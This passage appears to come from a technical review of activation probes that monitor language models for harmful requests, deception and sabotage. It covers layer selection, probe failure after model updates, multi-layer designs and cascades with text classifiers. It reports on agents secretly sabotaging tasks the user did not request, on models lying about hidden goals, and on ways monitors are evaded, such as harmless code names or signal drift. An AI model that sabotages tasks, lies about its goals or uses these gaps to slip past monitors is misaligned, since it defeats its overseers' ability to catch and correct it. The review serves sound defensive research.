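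The words the probe relies on may have nothing to do with harm. Karne and Balaji print three full sets of instructions as examples, and in all three, only the harmless version includes the word "please". If most of the data follows this pattern, a probe could do well by checking for politeness. Leaving out one task at a time doesn't prevent this, because the same language model wrote the reasons for every task. A validation set by other writers would be more likely to expose the problem.

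Karne and Balaji's solution was to exclude the first quarter of the layers, a limit they set before seeing any results with it. This lowered the probes' scores on the study's own test, where the AUROC on the harmful reasons stated as facts was 0.80 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 for π0.5. The limit is still a good idea if real harmful requests use different words from the examples, which seems likely.

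Even with such a limit, the probe may still rely on vocabulary, since information about individual words also survives in later layers. In two of the five runs on π0.5, the search picked the earliest layer allowed, which suggests that vocabulary may still have been biasing it towards layers near the input.

A more direct check is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same data. If it does about as well as the probe, the data can't show that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Many publicly available safety datasets would fail this check. Wu and Wei were able to run it on 14 of them, and the bag-of-words AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

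They therefore built their own data from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a harmful request about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes is paired with a harmless one about which printer makes passable stage money. In the truth data, each false answer is true of someone else, so the same words appear in true and false statements. The toy example with "pipe bomb" and "bath bomb" works the same way. The near-chance AUROC at the first layer is expected with such data, although it is also partly due to reading a formatting token instead of the statement.

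### Can an early layer work on unfamiliar text?

An early layer can sometimes work well. Dong and colleagues' best probe for Qwen3.5-9B read layer 2 of 32, and it still worked on new attacks in new environments. The probe read a formatting token at the start of the assistant's turn. That token's embedding is the same in every conversation, so attention must have brought in the evidence within two layers. Attention may have collected telltale words, such as commands in a document that shouldn't contain any. Such words could help detect prompt injections as long as attackers can't easily avoid them.

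The evidence for a general rule against the earliest layers is weaker than it once seemed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) linked probes in the first two layers to poor performance on new attack templates, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results are not supported. A developer should therefore judge an early layer by how well its probe does on unfamiliar text and against a bag-of-words classifier, rather than by its position in the model.

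### Carrying a layer choice over to another model

A developer who has a good layer for one model may hope to reuse it for the next. A change in the best layer doesn't show how much a monitor loses by staying at the old one. To find out, the developer has to run a full sweep on the new model and compare the AUROC at the old layer and the new best one.

Existing studies mostly report the best layers without this comparison, and their choices don't match closely. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 (39% of the way through the model) for their high-stakes probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio took their training examples from the same dataset but chose layer 20 of 32 (63%) in Llama-3.1-8B. High stakes may be detectable relatively earlier in the larger model, but the two teams also used different kinds of probe, and McKenzie and colleagues selected their layer by accuracy instead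 of AUROC.

Even a small change in the data can shift which layer is best. When Karne and Balaji left out a different task each time, the best layer of OpenVLA-OFT varied between 11 and 24. For Llama-2-7B, the language model it was built from, the best layer was always 14. A developer can repeat the sweep on different subsets of the data to see how stable a choice is before using it elsewhere.

Reusing one model's layer number in another is even riskier when their architectures differ. For example, the corresponding layer shifts by about seven between Engram-27B and its baseline.

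### Similarity between models at different depths

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems and used CKA to measure how similar the layers were in each pair of models. They split each model at a "decision point", the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The difference was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

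Taken at face value, this suggests that a layer choice carries over between models better in early layers than in later ones. That is little help for a hallucination monitor. By definition, a probe reading layers before the decision point can't predict whether the answer will be correct, so the monitor has to read the later layers, where models differ most. The finding could help more with properties that become readable earlier, such as the topic of a request.

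Two results are reasons not to rely on these numbers too much, though. Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. A value of 0.875 before the decision point may therefore mostly reflect the shared transformer architecture. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

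They also tested whether a probe for correct answers works on another model, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, but always guessing the more common label would have been right 62.9% of the time.

### Same layer, different coordinates

Two models can do similar work at the same depth and still represent it in unrelated directions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several copies of a 12-layer model that differed only in their random seed, then aligned two of them by their read-outs, the directions that the unembedding uses to score each next token. After alignment, the read-outs agreed, but the directions that encoded concepts in the earlier layers were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be.

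This fits the earlier point that the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Oskin tested this by inserting 13 different fixed rotations into the middle of the network over 25 training runs, and the models all reached about the same quality. A probe trained on a model from one seed is therefore useless on a model from another without a map between the two, as Dingeto also found in small models.

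The timing was more consistent across copies than the directions were. In all five copies that trained successfully, the MLPs' contributions turned towards the final prediction over the last four layers, while attention's contributions stayed at roughly a right angle to it throughout. This is some reason to expect that a good layer for one seed will be a reasonable first guess for another, if the developer refits the probe. But this pattern describes how the models form their predictions, not where they detect harm. In Xu's experiment with six seeds, the layers that mattered for recalling a code word differed between runs.

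### Does the training data matter more than the layer?

The strongest case against spending much time on layers comes from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. For each probe, the model processed the same true statements under two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell the two apart. The researchers varied the prompts, the statements, the tokens and the layer, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

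| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The prompts matter because they define what the probe learns to detect. A probe trained with generic instructions to be honest or deceptive had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, worse than guessing. The best prompts for that set, which described dishonesty under pressure, raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked those prompts after seeing the results, so developers should expect a smaller gain. When they used validation data to choose a single pair of prompts, the average AUROC over ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.721.

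However, the 2.7% for layers reflects a narrow comparison. The researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, which are all between about half and three-quarters of the way through. The share that a choice explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Suppose that the average AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts and 0.02 between layers, and that nothing else matters. Layers then explain

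0.02² / (0.02² + 0.10²) ≈ 4%

of the variance. If the sweep also included early layers where the probes barely beat chance, the standard deviation between layers might be 0.15. The same formula would then give 69%, although neither the model nor the prompts had changed.

The study shows that the exact layer matters little within a sensible range. Wu and Wei's results for their largest model fit this, since the best layer beat the last one by only 0.018. The gain was more substantial in their smallest models, at about 0.085.

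In their other comparisons, with 10,000 labels, letting the probe learn how to weight the last 64 tokens improved AUROC by 0.025 to 0.046 over reading only the last one. Choosing the right layer helped about as much. With only 100 labels, reading only the last token was better by 0.028 to 0.065. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same layer made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

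None of these comparisons covers a model update, after which the old layer may no longer be in the sensible range. If model E changes to model T in the toy example, better training data can't fix a probe placed after layer 2. A coarse sweep of layers is enough to catch such a change. In their main experiments with single-layer probes, Wu and Wei tried only five depths for most models (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%). A developer could do the same after each update, adding one or two earlier layers for properties such as prompt injection, and spend the time saved collecting more varied examples.

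## Reading several layers, and reading the text as well

A monitor that reads one layer works only while the signal stays readable there. A developer can reduce this dependence by reading several layers, which takes little extra compute because the model computes them all anyway. Reading more layers often makes a monitor more accurate, but it may still fail after a model update.

### Three ways to combine layers

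Let h₁ to hₙ be the activations at n layers, all at the same token. A concatenated probe joins them end to end and fits one set of weights:

score = σ(w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + wₙ · hₙ + b)

Training fits all the weights together, so a layer may get little weight if other layers already supply the same information.

An averaged monitor trains a separate probe at each layer and takes the mean of their scores:

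score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where each s = σ(w · h + b) for its own layer

Each probe has to detect the property without help from the other layers.

An any-layer alarm uses the same separate probes but raises a flag when at least one score passes its threshold. The drawback is that false alarms add up. If six probes each flag 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they flag

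1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

If six probes each flag 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get about 59,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from a single probe. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.17% of harmless prompts, so it would also miss more harmful ones. But probes in the same model probably share many of their errors, and if all six flagged exactly the same prompts, the total would stay at 1%. A developer should therefore set the thresholds by counting how many stored harmless prompts trigger at least one probe.

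### Anthropic's all-layer probe and Google's single layer

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards, and set the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

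Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers, but calls the benefit of reading many layers substantial. This is fairly direct evidence that reading more layers helps, because the comparison varies the number of layers within one method, but it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

Running such a probe takes almost no compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

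Training is more awkward because of the amount of data. An 80-layer model produces 1.3 MB of activations per token, so a single 1,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 GB. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store and reload them.

Kramár and colleagues made the opposite choice for Gemini. Their probes read one layer from the middle of the model, and most of their design work went into combining tokens. One of their designs, MultiMax, passes the activation at each token j through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ and then computes

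score = maxⱼ(v₁ · yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(vₘ · yⱼ)

Each v is a learned direction whose score comes from its highest-scoring token alone, so a short attack still counts fully in a long, otherwise harmless prompt. Another version takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

Reading many tokens and reading many layers protect against different problems. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typos in one part of a prompt lowered the performance of a probe on a single token by about 12 percentage points, but lowered that of probes on the whole sequence by at most 0.5. A larger probe on the single token did no better. However, reading every token at one layer doesn't help if the signal is no longer present at that layer.

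The Anthropic and Google systems monitor different models for different threats, so their results don't show which design is better.

### Do the gains come from the extra layers?

Two other methods did much better than single-layer probes, but both changed more than the number of layers. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, describe SIREN, which detects harmful prompts and responses in four steps:

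1. Average each layer's activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the result, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
2. Keep only the entries ("neurons") with the largest weights.
3. Multiply each layer's neurons by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well that layer's probe did on validation data.
4. Join the neurons from all layers and train a small neural network on them.

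The researchers used seven public safety datasets and measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer linear probe averaged about 79, and SIREN reached 86.7.

The paper's other experiments account for only a little of this gain of about 8 points. On two smaller models, weighting the layers by performance added 1.3 points over weighting them equally. Dropping neurons added at most 0.7 points over keeping them all. The rest must come mainly from the extra layers or from replacing the linear probe with a neural network. Jiao and colleagues didn't train the same kind of network on one layer, so their results can't separate the two. Wu and Wei found that a small network was hardly better than a linear probe at the same layer, which suggests that the extra layers matter more, but their tests used different data.

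SIREN also beat Qwen3Guard-4B, a text classifier built from the same base model, by 86.7 to 83.4. This comparison favours SIREN because it had trained on other examples from the same seven datasets. In a fairer test on reasoning traces from a dataset new to SIREN, it beat the text classifiers by an average of 11.2 points for the largest models.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations just after a response's first token to predict whether the whole response will be harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, its mean F1 over five datasets was 73.1, compared with 59.9 for the best single-layer probe. Like SIREN, it selects neurons, weights layers and ends with a neural network. It also groups neurons that behave similarly and averages each group.

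A further comparison kept all the layers and varied only the selection and grouping:

| What the classifier reads from all layers | F1, Llama-3.1-8B, one dataset | Mean F1, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Selected neurons | 75.7 | 86.7 |
| Selected neurons, grouped | 78.5 | 88.3 |

Selection and grouping therefore added 5 to 8 points without any extra layers, so they could account for a large part of the 13-point gain. The Llama column needs some caution because the paper lists the full activations as 92,160 numbers, which isn't a multiple of the model's width of 4,096.

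The single-layer baseline also looks unreliable. The layer chosen as best scored 59.9, but the last layer scored 60.9, so the selection method evidently missed the best one. The datasets were small too. The one in the Llama column had only 428 usable responses for training, validation and testing combined.

Bakker and Louizos found no consistent benefit from reading all layers. Their all-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two safety datasets, slightly below the 0.965 and 0.886 of ordinary probes at 80% of the model's depth. The all-layer probe did better, 0.818 to 0.779, at predicting whether a maths solution would be correct. The all-layer probes also used an unusual representation, described below, so here too the layers aren't the only difference.

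Reading extra layers may help most when the monitored text is varied. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, scaled each layer's attention and MLP steps up and down, then counted how often the model still responded safely to harmful requests in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 stood out for Dutch.

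The researchers then scored fine-tuning examples by adding the score from one shared layer to the average score from layers specific to the language. They removed the examples that seemed most likely to make a model less safe. Models fine-tuned on the remaining data gave 39% as many harmful responses as models fine-tuned on randomly chosen data. The figure was 45% with the strongest single-layer method. The multi-layer method did better on three of the four models and about equally well on the fourth.

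### Averaged probes for detecting sabotage

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested averaged monitors on AI agents that were secretly working on a task their user hadn't requested. The probes had learned from about 153,000 labelled transcripts to detect statements that a model has reason to know are false. After each step an agent took, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and a ready-made answer.

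They trained one probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The monitor's score was

score = average over the six layers of [σ(s(No)) − σ(s(Yes))]

where s(No) and s(Yes) are a layer's raw probe scores after each answer. Subtracting the two removes whatever the rest of the transcript contributes equally to both. The method leaves out any layer whose probe has barely learned the task, but all six layers passed.

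The researchers compared these averaged probes with two larger designs that read the same six layers jointly. On agents running on Kimi K3, the AUROC was 0.89 for averaged linear probes, 0.94 for averaged small neural networks and 0.98 for both joint designs. On the largest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, the AUROCs of the four designs were within 0.05 of one another. Averaged linear probes had the highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate of any monitor on the largest Nemotron model.

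The joint designs had another advantage on Kimi K3, because they read every token of the last exchange, while the averaged probes read only one. They were also far larger than the averaged linear probes, with 5.5 and 8.1 million parameters compared with 43,000. But size can't explain their lead over the averaged neural networks, which had 11 million parameters. Every design read six layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether six averaged layers are better than a single layer.

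### Does a more accurate monitor survive relocation?

Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between models, but the other studies tested each monitor only on the model it was trained on, so their gains don't show what happens when a signal moves. A concatenated probe learns how much weight to give each layer from the way one model arranges its computation, and those weights stay the same when the arrangement changes.

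Adding noise to the toy example shows how much this can matter. In model E, an n-gram table supplies the flag before layer 1, so the flag is present after both layer 2 and layer 6. Suppose the average harmful score is 1 higher than the average harmless score at both layers, and the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 after layer 2 and 0.5 after layer 6. If the developer then switches to model T, where attention writes the flag in layer 5, the signal after layer 2 disappears, while the signal and noise after layer 6 stay the same.

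The best concatenated probe for E gives each layer a weight proportional to its gap divided by the variance of its noise, which works out as 0.8 for layer 2 and 0.2 for layer 6. This table shows the recall of each frozen monitor at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor trained on E | Recall on E | Recall on T |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 only | 95% | 1% |
| Layer 6 only | 37% | 37% |
| Concatenated | 98% | 8% |
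| Averaged (before the sigmoid) | 89% | 30% |
| Any-layer alarm | 94% | 29% |

The concatenated probe is the best monitor on E but almost useless on T, because most of its weight is on a layer that contains only noise in T. Refitting it would move all the weight to layer 6 and raise its recall to 37%. The averaged monitor and the any-layer alarm do much better without refitting because their layer-6 probe was trained separately to detect the flag.

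In real models, the noise at different layers is correlated, because what one layer adds usually stays in the residual stream. A concatenated probe might then subtract one layer's activations from another's to cancel the shared noise, which would make it depend even more on the old arrangement.

Separate probes help only if the signal was already readable in the old model at the location where the new model puts it. Suppose the developer starts with T and switches to a version of E that erases the flag in layer 4. The flag is then present after layer 2 but not after layer 6. The layer-2 probe was trained on activations from T that didn't contain the flag, so its weights are arbitrary, and all the frozen monitors fail.

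Probes at several layers still need refitting after a model update, but having them can make the repair easier. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitted probes reached only 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. A developer who already has probes at several layers can refit them all and check whether the signal is still readable at another layer.

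### Training on several versions of a model

A developer could also train one probe on activations from several past versions, so that the same weights have to work for all of them. In the noisy example, if the developer uses linear discriminant analysis to fit a concatenated probe on equal numbers of examples from E and T, the weights become 0.4 for layer 2 and 0.6 for layer 6. Recall is then 80% on E and 33% on T. Compared with training on E alone, this lowers accuracy on E but raises it on T.

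The same approach could work for drift. If one version of the model writes the flag in the second entry of the stream and another writes it in the third, a probe with weights (0, 1, 1) detects both, provided nothing else uses those entries. But the probe could still fail on an arrangement that none of the past versions had.

No one seems to have published a test of a probe trained on several versions of one model and then applied unchanged to the next. The closest system that Bakker and Louizos describe is ACT-ViT (2025), which trains a shared neural network on labelled activations from several different models. It needs a newly trained adapter for each new model, so it doesn't show that a frozen monitor would keep working.

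Bakker and Louizos propose a different way to reuse a probe. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe every new text by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor. If g(x) is the activations of text x at all layers, joined end to end, the number for anchor a is the angle

R(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

For a new model, the developer runs the anchors through it again, without labels, and applies the old probe to the new angles.

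This suits computation that moves between layers because g(x) · g(a) is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so a signal that changes layer but not size contributes the same amount. Rotating the axes of a layer doesn't affect the angles either. However, a signal that appears earlier may persist through more layers and contribute more to the sum, and a weak signal at one layer may hardly change the angle.

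On average, probes moved to another model this way kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. They also held up better than ordinary probes after model updates. Results varied a lot by task. For probes predicting correct answers to two-choice questions, AUROC fell from 0.962 on the original model to 0.959 on other models for MMLU, but from 0.891 to 0.725 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some transfers failed even though the property was still easy to decode in the new model, so the developer needs labelled examples to check the result.

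### What a text classifier can and can't see

A text classifier reads only words, so its scores don't change if an update moves a signal inside the monitored model but leaves the answers unchanged. A developer can build such a classifier from probes by running SIREN on a separate model that never changes. This requires one pass through the separate model for each text.

Text classifiers have weak points too. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which the model used harmless names, such as "food flavorings", for dangerous chemicals. A classifier that read only the response could miss these. In tests by human attackers, classifiers that read the prompt and response together had about half as many serious failures per attempt as separate classifiers for each.

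Sometimes the text doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was true. A text classifier can't tell identical denials apart, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

The result was less consistent across the eight models with hidden goals, where AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The researchers trained a new probe for each model, so they didn't test frozen probes. A simpler method worked about as well. They asked the model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

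When the text does show what an agent is doing, the two kinds of monitor perform more similarly. In one set of tests, the best probe for detecting sabotage had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor running on Kimi K3.

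### When the probe decides what the classifier sees

Probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. They also found that combining the probe with the text classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone.

In Anthropic's production system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score for these is

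z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where each z is a score before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75. The system costs about a fortieth as much as running a text classifier on everything. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the earlier text classifier that read whole exchanges. These counts are too small to show that the new system is safer, but the saving is clear.

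Kramár and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and a language model that uses two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model classifies prompts with scores in between. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large.

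Neither arrangement protects against a probe losing its signal, because in both, the text classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores low. If the probe passes on 98% of harmful exchanges before an update and only 40% after it, the whole system can then catch at most 40%, however good the text classifier is.

A developer could send a random sample of traffic to the text classifier, but this would be a slow way to detect a broken probe. If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a 1% sample contains about one harmful conversation a day. Running stored harmful prompts through the new model would expose a broken probe before release. Until the probe has passed that test, the text classifier needs to run on all the traffic.
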